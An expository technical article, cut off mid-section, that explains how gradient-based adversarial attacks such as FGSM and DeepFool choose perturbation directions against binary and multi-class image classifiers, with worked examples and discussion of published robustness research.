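# How gradient-based attacks choose perturbation directions in binary and multi-class classifiers

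## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does it have to cross?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. A classifier is a program, often a neural network, that has learned from examples to sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale". After a very small change to its pixel values, the same network labels it "turtle".

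Whether a perturbation causes an error depends on more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. For one small network, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images.

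An image with d pixels is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a perturbation is an arrow that starts at that point. An adversarial perturbation differs from noise in its direction, which the attack computes from the network instead of picking at random. The best direction depends on where the network's answer changes.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier with K classes takes an input x and returns K raw scores called logits, f_1(x) to f_K(x), one for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit (the argmax rule).

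Logits can take any value, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

For example, softmax turns logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. It keeps the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest probability. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

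Training a classifier requires a single number that measures how badly it does on an input x whose correct class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −ln p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.42 when this probability is 0.66 and rises to about 2.30 when it drops to 0.10.

The input gradient of the loss, written ∇J, is a list of d slopes, one for each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel alone changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes this one as well. In training, the gradient concerns the network's weights, and the weights move so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. For a small perturbation δ,

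J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J · δ

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is the first-order approximation: it replaces the loss near x with a flat slope. Each logit has an input gradient too, and some attacks work with those instead of the gradient of the loss.

### Decision regions and the boundaries between them

The argmax rule divides the input space into decision regions, each containing all the inputs that receive a particular label. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the decision boundary as the set of points that have differently labelled points arbitrarily close to them. An adversarial perturbation has to move the input across this boundary.

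With two classes there is one boundary, the set of inputs where f_1 = f_2. In a neural network, the boundary may have a complicated shape, or even several separate pieces, but every point on it satisfies the same equation. The attacker therefore has one quantity to reduce, the logit gap, which is the logit of the current class minus that of the other class. The label changes when the gap drops below zero.

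With more than two classes, the current class has a separate logit gap to each of its K−1 competitors. Each gap is zero on the pairwise boundary between the two classes. The input stays in the current class's region while all K−1 gaps are positive and leaves when any one turns negative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write the region as an intersection of conditions, one per competitor. If the logits are linear functions of the input, the region is a convex polyhedron, and each of its flat faces is a piece of one pairwise boundary. With ten classes, only nine of the 45 pairs include the current class, so its region has at most nine faces.

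A simple example has three classes and inputs that are points (x₁, x₂) in the plane. Class A has a logit of 0 everywhere, class B has the logit x₁ − 2, and class C has the logit x₂ − 1. The classifier predicts A wherever x₁ is below 2 and x₂ is below 1, which is the region below and to the left of the point (2, 1). Three borders meet at that point. The border between A and B runs straight down from it, the border between A and C runs straight to the left, and the border between B and C climbs to the right at 45 degrees.

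The point (0, 0) is inside A. Moving just over 2 to the right from there ends in B, and moving just over 1 up ends in C. No move down or to the left changes the label, however long it is. A point that travels diagonally up and to the right enters C at (1, 1). At (2, 2) it meets the line where A and B have equal logits, but the label stays C because C outscores both, so only part of this pairwise boundary separates decision regions.

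Some competitors contribute no face to a class's region. Suppose we add a class D with the logit 2x₁ − 8. A and D tie along the line x₁ = 4, where both have a logit of 0, but B has a logit of 2 there, so A and D never share a border. D wins only beyond x₁ = 6. A's region still has two sides even though A now has three competitors, which is why K−1 is an upper limit on the number of sides.

In a deep network the logits are not linear and the faces can curve, but the same K−1 conditions define the region.

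### What counts as small

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change in any single pixel. Three perturbations of a four-pixel image show how the two differ.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
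| (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first two perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm, although one spreads the change over every pixel and the other changes only one. The first and third have the same ℓ∞ norm, because once one pixel has changed by 0.1, changing the other three by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. A perturbation is small under ℓ∞ if no pixel changes much, so an attacker benefits from changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Under ℓ2, the combined change across all pixels has to be small.

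When every pixel changes by the same amount, the difference between the perturbation's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 2.8.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, base their argument for the max norm on how cameras and files store images. With 8 bits per pixel, an image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that stays below that precision in every pixel. Robustness tests often use larger budgets, and 8/255 is typical.

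The most suitable norm depends on the application. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) note that limiting the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm normally causes slight changes across all pixels, which resemble blur. Limiting the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, causes large changes in a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. For a spam filter, a more natural measure is the number of words the spammer has to change.

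### Two problems for an attacker

An attacker wants a small change to cause a large error, but shrinking the change also limits the error. Attacks therefore fix one of the two and optimise the other.

A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε and looks for the most damage within it:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack requires a change of label and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

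minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

In both problems the perturbed image must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The loss in the first problem is a proxy for the attacker's goal of changing the label. With two classes it is a reliable proxy, because the label flips exactly when the probability of the correct class falls below one half. With three classes there is no such threshold. Suppose an attack moves the probabilities in the earlier example from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The loss nearly doubles, from 0.42 to 0.80, but the label stays the same. If the attack had instead moved the remaining 0.55 to a single competitor, the label would have changed at the same loss.

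Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, that gradient descent cannot solve the second problem directly. Whether the label has changed is a yes-or-no condition, so it has no slope to follow. Minimum-norm attacks therefore rely on approximations. Any perturbation they find that changes the label gives an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, since the attack may have missed a smaller one.

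Researchers also score the two kinds of attack differently. For fixed-budget attacks, they report the success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs whose label changes, at a stated perturbation size. For minimum-norm attacks, they report the mean or median perturbation size. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the success rate depends heavily on the budget ε, so an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. Plotting the success rate over a range of budgets shows this variation. A minimum-norm attack produces the curve directly, because each input counts as a success at any budget at least as large as the perturbation found for it, while a fixed-budget attack has to be run again at several budgets.

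There is some disagreement about which problem matters more. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) observe in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, that a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so a serious attacker would go further and aim for a confident error. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Their argument is sound for testing security, but the minimum-norm problem is the right one for measuring how far an input lies from the boundary, and in which direction, because its solution ends at the nearest point where the label changes.

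Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same. Biggio and Roli, who call them error-generic and error-specific, illustrate the difference with three classes of coloured points. A blue point may move anywhere within a circle around its starting position. The untargeted attack moves it towards the red region, which is closest, and the targeted attack moves it towards the green region, which the attacker has picked. With K classes, the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the K−1 minimal targeted perturbations, one for each wrong label.

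In their formula for the untargeted attack, Biggio and Roli describe the competing class with the highest logit as the closest one. Its boundary may not be the closest in the input space, because the distance to a pairwise boundary depends on both the initial logit gap and how fast that gap shrinks as the input moves.

### Where the attacks came from

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the interest in deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter. These attacks changed the words with the largest weights first. In a linear classifier the weights are the gradient, so the attacks were already following the gradient.

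Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, but that attack was suited to linear classifiers. In the same year Biggio, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues evaded nonlinear detectors, including neural networks, with a fixed-budget attack on two-class problems. It used gradient descent to change each input by no more than a maximum distance.

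Szegedy and colleagues made a similar discovery while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for these images. Their targeted, minimum-norm attack used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and was slow.

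The two attacks central to this subject followed soon after. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It takes one step of fixed size along the sign of the loss gradient, which gives a quick answer to the fixed-budget problem in ℓ∞. Its speed made it practical to train classifiers on perturbed inputs so that they are harder to fool, which is called adversarial training. A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed DeepFool for the minimum-norm problem. It treats the pairwise boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. They criticised FGSM as only a coarse approximation of the optimal perturbation. That is fair if the aim is the smallest change, but FGSM sets its step size in advance and does not search for the smallest one.

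Both attacks assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute any gradient. This setting serves as a worst-case test. Attackers without such access can train a substitute model on similar data and use perturbations computed on it, because many perturbations that work on one model also work on another.

Some later attacks that take many gradient steps are stronger than FGSM and DeepFool. When Cinà and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these two methods were among the weakest ℓ∞ attacks.

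## Which direction is best when there are only two classes?

With two classes, an attacker has only one logit gap, f(x), to close. The best direction is the one that reduces f fastest for a given perturbation size. If the logits are linear in the input, algebra gives this direction exactly, and it depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

### The shortest route to a flat boundary

When both logits are linear, so is the gap: f(x) = w·x + b. The vector w is the gradient of the gap and holds one weight for each pixel. A perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ wherever the input lies. The attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible, and Hölder's inequality limits its size:

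|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm on w is the dual of the norm on δ. It is the most a perturbation of size 1 can change the gap. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can choose the change to each pixel separately. The attacker lowers pixels with positive weights by ε and raises those with negative weights by ε. Each change reduces the gap by ε times the absolute value of the pixel's weight, for a total reduction of ε‖w‖₁. The best perturbation is therefore δ = −ε sign(w), which *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) proves using Hölder's inequality.

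An ℓ2 constraint limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the attacker should change pixels with larger weights more. The best perturbation is δ = −ε w/‖w‖₂, which is perpendicular to the boundary and lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₂.

The input reaches the boundary when the drop equals the original gap, which gives its distance from the boundary in each norm:

ℓ∞ distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

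ℓ2 distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) state the same result as a condition on fixed-budget attacks in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. An attack of size ε can succeed only if ε times the dual norm of w is at least |f(x)|.

For an input with three pixels, weights w = (3, −1, 0.5) and a gap of 1, the ℓ∞ distance is 1/‖w‖₁ = 1/4.5 ≈ 0.222 and the ℓ2 distance is 1/‖w‖₂ ≈ 1/3.20 ≈ 0.312. The table shows the best step under each of three norms, all of which bring the gap to exactly zero. Under ℓ1, the attacker should change only the pixel with the largest weight.

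| Best step under | Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.222, 0.222, −0.222) | 0.222 | 0.385 | 0.667 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.293, 0.098, −0.049) | 0.293 | 0.312 | 0.439 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.333, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each step is the smallest in its own norm and larger than necessary in the other two. The sign step has an ℓ2 length of 0.385, 23% more than the minimum, because it moves the third pixel as far as the first even though the first has six times the weight. The formulas also leave out the limits on pixel values. A pixel that is already black can't get darker, so an attack on a real image may need a slightly larger budget.

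### Why FGSM and DeepFool start in the same direction

FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, while DeepFool works with the gradients of the logits. With two classes, these give the same direction. If the current label is the correct one, the cross-entropy loss depends on the input only through the gap:

J = ln(1 + exp(−f(x)))

Differentiating gives

∇J = −(1 − p_y) ∇f(x)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The vector −∇f is the gradient difference, the gradient of the other class's logit minus that of the current class's logit. The factor 1 − p_y is always positive, so the loss gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient difference. In the example, a gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73, and the loss gradient is 0.27 times (−3, 1, −0.5). A more confident classifier would have a shorter gradient, but FGSM keeps only the signs.

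The derivation holds even when f is nonlinear, so FGSM takes the best first-order ℓ∞ direction for any differentiable two-class classifier. With more classes, this is no longer guaranteed because the loss gradient is a mixture of several gradient differences.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool for the ℓ2 norm but also give a version for ℓ∞. With two classes, its first step is

r = −(f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₁) sign(∇f(x))

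DeepFool's ℓ∞ step has the same direction as the FGSM step, and its size is the ℓ∞ distance to the linearised boundary. In FGSM, the attacker chooses the step size ε. In the example, ε = 0.1 lowers the gap only to 0.55, so the attack fails, while ε = 0.3 lowers it to −0.35, which is further than necessary. DeepFool computes the required size, 0.222, from the gap.

FGSM and DeepFool perturb an input differently when the classifier already gets it wrong. FGSM increases the loss for the correct class, which pushes the input deeper into the wrong region. DeepFool uses the predicted label and moves the input toward the boundary, so it may correct the mistake.

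The ℓ2 version of DeepFool steps along the gradient, which in the example is 36 degrees away from the sign direction that FGSM uses. Comparing the two attacks by ℓ2 length therefore puts FGSM at a disadvantage even when the boundary is flat. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the sign step is about 25% longer than the best ℓ2 step, and the gap grows when a few pixels account for most of the gradient.

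### DeepFool on a curved boundary

In a neural network, f is nonlinear, so a single step based on the gradient at the starting point may stop short of the boundary or go past it. Binary DeepFool corrects for this by repeating the linear calculation. At the current point x_i it replaces f by its flat approximation, f(x_i) + ∇f(x_i)·r, and takes the shortest step that brings the approximation to zero:

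r_i = −f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖₂²

DeepFool takes the ℓ2 step from the linear case, with the local gradient in place of w. If the label has not changed at the new point, it computes a new gradient there and takes another step. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

Suppose an image has a single pixel x, with f(x) = x² − 1 and a boundary at x = 1. Starting at x = 2, and ignoring the usual limits on pixel values, f is 3 and its slope is 4, so the first step moves x down by 0.75 to 1.25. The next two steps lead to 1.025 and 1.0003. The points get very close to the boundary but never cross it, because this f always lies above its linear approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handle such cases by multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02. Here that increases the total move from 0.9997 to 1.0197, which puts x at about 0.98, on the other side of the boundary.

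This procedure is a form of Newton's method, the standard way to solve an equation by following tangent lines. Newton's method normally has as many equations as unknowns, but an attacker has one equation, f(x) = 0, and one unknown per pixel, so the flat approximation is zero on a whole plane of points. Choosing the nearest point on that plane gives the variant called the normal flow algorithm, which Fassino and Torrente (2010) describe for any number of equations in *Simple Varieties for Empirical Points*. With a single equation, its step is the same as DeepFool's.

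Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, give conditions under which the method reaches a solution, and their analysis works for any norm. Suppose that the gradient's dual norm never falls below μ and that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step then has length at most |f|/μ. The flat approximation is wrong by at most L/2 times the square of that length, so the gap that remains is at most

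L f² / (2μ²)

This bound is smaller than the old gap whenever |f| is below 2μ²/L. The steps then converge quickly on the boundary, because each new bound depends on the square of the previous gap. In the one-pixel example, the slope is at least 2 between the start and the boundary and changes by 2 per unit, so the limit is 4, and the starting gap of 3 is below it.

DeepFool is sure to reach the boundary if the input starts close enough to it, the gradient never gets too small, and f doesn't curve too much near the boundary. For inputs that start farther away, Polyak and Tremba shorten the early steps. Under similar assumptions, they also show that a point with f = 0 exists within |f|/μ of the input, which extends the distance formula to nonlinear classifiers as an upper bound.

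Many neural networks violate the smoothness assumption because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient therefore jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) adapts the method to non-smooth functions like these by using a generalised derivative to build the linear approximation.

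An attack can reach the boundary without finding its nearest point, and Polyak and Tremba say explicitly that they cannot guarantee finding it. For example, with two pixels and f = 2 − x₁ − x₂², an attack starting at (0, 0.5) has a gap of 1.75 and a gradient of (−1, −1). DeepFool's first step leads to (0.875, 1.375), which is already across the boundary, so the attack stops with a perturbation of length 1.24. The nearest boundary point is near (0.31, 1.30), at a distance of 0.86. Part of the excess comes from overshooting, since the same direction crosses the boundary after 0.93. The rest comes from using the gradient at the starting point, which has a different direction from the gradient where the perturbation crosses the boundary.

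*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) found both errors in a ten-class network trained on CIFAR-10. When DeepFool's perturbations were shrunk to around 90% of their original length, most still changed the label. The paper also measured the angle between each perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary at the crossing point. This angle must be zero for a minimal perturbation, but for many of DeepFool's it was not. Searching along the same direction for the exact crossing point fixes the first error with little extra computation. On another CIFAR-10 network, this search reduced DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbation size from 0.19 to 0.16.

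### What the first FGSM experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. For this classifier, no perturbation within the per-pixel limit ε lowers the logit gap more than the FGSM step does. The error rate was 1.6% on the unperturbed images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

The same attack was run on several ten-class models, where a single step along the loss gradient only approximates the best direction. These models included a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points.

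| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate after FGSM | Mean confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A budget of 0.25 is large, at about 64 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. This is far above the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues use to justify the max norm. They argue that people can still read the digits because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. In a demonstration on one photograph, a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, misclassify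 it.

The linear case also shows what adversarial training does. The worst perturbation lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₁, so training on the worst case means replacing the loss ln(1 + exp(−f)) with

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − f))

There is no need to generate perturbed images. The extra term resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, but it loses its effect once the classifier has a large margin, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

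Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after an FGSM step. Its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training on images with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by 0.25, the same maximum size as the FGSM step, barely helped. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, so the direction of the training perturbations mattered more than their size.

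### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these results to linearity. If the n weights have an average absolute value of m, the best ℓ∞ perturbation changes the gap by εmn. As the number of pixels n increases, the perturbation's max norm stays at ε, but its effect on the gap grows in proportion to n.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the gap by only 0.005, but changing every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction moves it by 3.92. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the gap typically moves by 0.14, which is 28 times less. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size. This fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random noise causes far fewer errors than smaller adversarial perturbations.

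Goodfellow and colleagues extend this to deep networks by arguing that common designs behave almost linearly because linear behaviour makes them easier to train. When they varied ε for one image of a 4, the ten logits of a maxout network changed along straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. On this account, any perturbation that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient will work if it is large enough, so the direction does not need to be exact.

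They also tested whether different models make the same mistakes, which should happen if the models all resemble one linear classifier. They made adversarial images for a maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and an RBF network, which is far from linear. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

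Researchers disagree about how linear a network is along an attack direction. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe a ReLU network as a linear classifier whose weights depend on the input, and argue that a small perturbation switches few units, so the weights barely change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces between images and their FGSM versions and found many. FGSM directions also tended to cross more pieces than random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

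The number of pieces rules out exact linearity, but FGSM requires only approximate linearity. The slope can change slightly at hundreds of kinks while the gap keeps falling at nearly the same rate. Measuring curvature around real inputs tests this weaker assumption more directly than counting pieces does.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that adding pixels increases both the effect of the perturbation, w·δ, and the score of the image, w·x. If both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, the extra pixels don't help the attacker.

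They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and adding a little noise at both sizes. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a flat boundary with a wide margin. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the test images took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these are 0.16 and 0.155, so the change per pixel stayed almost the same even though the number of pixels grew 51-fold.

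This refutes the claim that more pixels always make a classifier easier to fool, but enlarging an image is a special way to add dimensions. The new pixels are nearly copies of their neighbours, so their contributions to the score add up just as the attacker's changes do. The contributions of independent features partly cancel, so the score grows only with the square root of the number of features.

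Vilucchio and colleagues analyse inputs of this second kind, with independent, normally distributed features and a classifier whose weights are partly random. They count only attacks that leave the score under the true rule unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. If the ℓ2 budget is a fixed fraction of the input's typical length, the probability that such an attack exists approaches one as the dimension grows, unless the classifier matches the true rule perfectly. Classifiers with few nonzero weights can also be an exception. Dimension therefore matters when the added features carry new variation. Real photographs lie somewhere between the two cases.

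Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear SVM that has no adversarial examples, even though its inputs have 10,000 dimensions. In their two classes of 100×100 images, the left half is random noise and the right half is either all black or all white. The SVM gives no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

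Their own explanation is that the boundary can be strongly tilted relative to the data. Suppose all inputs have x₂ = 0, with one class at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1. The classifiers f = x₁ and f = x₁ + 10x₂ are equal on every such input, so no test on this data can tell them apart. But by the distance formula, the ℓ2 distance from each input to the boundary is 1 for the first classifier and 1/√101, or about 0.1, for the second. The second boundary is tilted along x₂, and an attacker can use that direction even though the data does not vary in it.

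Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between w and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In their SVM experiments, they varied the regularisation, the penalty that stops a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. With strong regularisation on the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4 degrees, and the perturbations needed to change the classification were large and visible. With weak regularisation, the angle rose to about 83 degrees, and much smaller perturbations were enough. Test error was lowest between these extremes, so the steepest tilts came from overfitting and did not improve accuracy.

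Replacing 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise made the contrast even sharper. A regularised SVM had a tilt of 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and its tilt reached 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled it were faint and looked like static, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though the SVM was linear.

Regularisation did not always prevent the problem. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the best regularised SVM had a test error of only 1.5% but a tilt of almost exactly 90 degrees. Perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its predictions, because the rescaling had magnified directions that contained only rounding errors.

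These experiments show that two linear classifiers can have similar accuracy but very different distances to the boundary, which does not follow from the linearity argument alone. Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, but the experiments do not show this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends this hypothesis and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient would then point along directions in which real images vary, and an attack that follows it would produce more recognisable changes.

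## What direction does the fast gradient sign method take with many classes?

With two classes, FGSM takes the best first-order ℓ∞ step because there is only one gradient difference to follow. With K classes there are K−1 differences, one for each wrong class, and the loss gradient combines them all, so the FGSM step may not point towards any one wrong class.

### The loss gradient as a weighted average

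Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

J = −f_y + ln(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Differentiating the logarithm multiplies each class's logit gradient by that class's probability:

∇J = −∇f_y + p_1∇f_1 + … + p_K∇f_K

The correct class appears twice, with a total coefficient of p_y − 1. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Sharing ∇f_y out among the wrong classes gives

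∇J = Σ p_k u_k, where k runs over the wrong classes and u_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y

The vector u_k is the gradient difference for class k. Dividing the weights p_k by their total, 1 − p_y, makes them add up to 1, so the loss gradient is a weighted average of the gradient differences, multiplied by 1 − p_y. FGSM's direction depends on this average but not on the multiplier.

The ratio between the weights of two wrong classes depends only on the difference between their logits. A logit that is higher by 1 gives a class 2.7 times the weight, and one that is higher by 3 gives it 20 times the weight. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the same sum in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* and illustrate their analysis with ten logits. The correct class has a logit of 3.8, and the three highest wrong classes have 3.6, 2.5 and 1.7. Those three have 62%,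 21% and 9% of the weight, and the other six wrong classes share 8%.

Small weights can add up when there are many classes. If the runner-up leads every other incorrect class by at least three logits, it has at least 71% of the weight in a ten-class problem. In a thousand-class problem, it could have as little as 2%, and only a lead of about 6.9 logits would guarantee it at least half the weight.

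The mixing does little harm if the gradient differences point in similar directions. Every u_k contains −∇f_y, which lowers the correct class's logit. The average keeps this term at full strength but dilutes the gradients of the competing logits. If the gradient differences for two competitors with similar weights have opposite signs at a pixel, their contributions largely cancel. A competitor with a low probability has almost no influence, even if its boundary is close. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024), which uses attacks to explore the inputs around an image, adds targeted attacks because untargeted ones may neglect information about the other classes.

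### A three-class example

Suppose a linear classifier gives the correct class a logit of 2, class A a logit of 1 and class B a logit of 0.9. The input has three pixels, with no limits on their values, and the gradient differences are

u_A = (4, −3, 1) and u_B = (−3, 4, 1)

The probabilities are 0.588, 0.216 and 0.196. The loss gradient is

0.216 × (4, −3, 1) + 0.196 × (−3, 4, 1) ≈ (0.28, 0.13, 0.41)

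FGSM therefore raises all three pixels, although reaching A fastest requires lowering the second pixel and reaching B fastest requires lowering the first.

| Step | Signs | Fall in gap to A, per unit of ε | Fall in gap to B, per unit of ε | ε needed to reach a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (+, +, +) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Aimed at A | (+, −, +) | 8 | −6 | 0.125 |
| Aimed at B | (−, +, +) | −6 | 8 | 0.1375 |

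FGSM needs four times the smallest possible budget. Taking signs makes the problem worse, because the second pixel moves by the full ε even though its two contributions nearly cancel. An ℓ2 step along the unmodified gradient would need to be 2.3 times the smallest possible length.

FGSM increases the loss fastest at first, but only over a very short distance. The loss curves upwards even when the logits are linear, because a competitor's weight grows as its logit rises. Above an ε of about 0.03, the step aimed at A produces a higher loss than the FGSM step. At ε = 0.125, the loss is 0.77 for the step aimed at A and 0.64 for the FGSM step. So FGSM can miss the best perturbation even when the attacker's only aim is to maximise the loss.

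A targeted version of FGSM avoids the problem here. To raise the probability of A, it follows the gradient of ln p_A, which is

p_y u_A + p_B (u_A − u_B) ≈ (3.7, −3.1, 0.6)

These signs match those of u_A, so a step of only 0.125 is needed. The correct class usually has most of the probability, which gives u_A most of the weight. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) examines the limiting case, where the classifier assigns almost all the probability to one class. The remaining terms are then negligible, so the targeted gradient is almost exactly the gradient difference between that class and the target.

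The conflict between competing classes also complicates adversarial training. For two classes, the worst-case loss of a linear classifier has an exact formula, because one perturbation increases the loss most. With more classes, a simple replacement is to assume that every gap falls by its maximum at once. In the example at ε = 0.125, this gives a loss of 1.07, but no single perturbation can raise the loss above 0.77. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, where they train a linear output layer to withstand perturbations of its inputs. Their reformulation is exact for two classes but only an upper bound for multi-class cross-entropy.

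### Why the scale of the logits matters

Multiplying all three logits by 10 gives 20, 10 and 9. The order of the classes stays the same for every input, so no boundary moves. The logit gaps and the gradient differences both grow tenfold, so the distances to the boundaries don't change.

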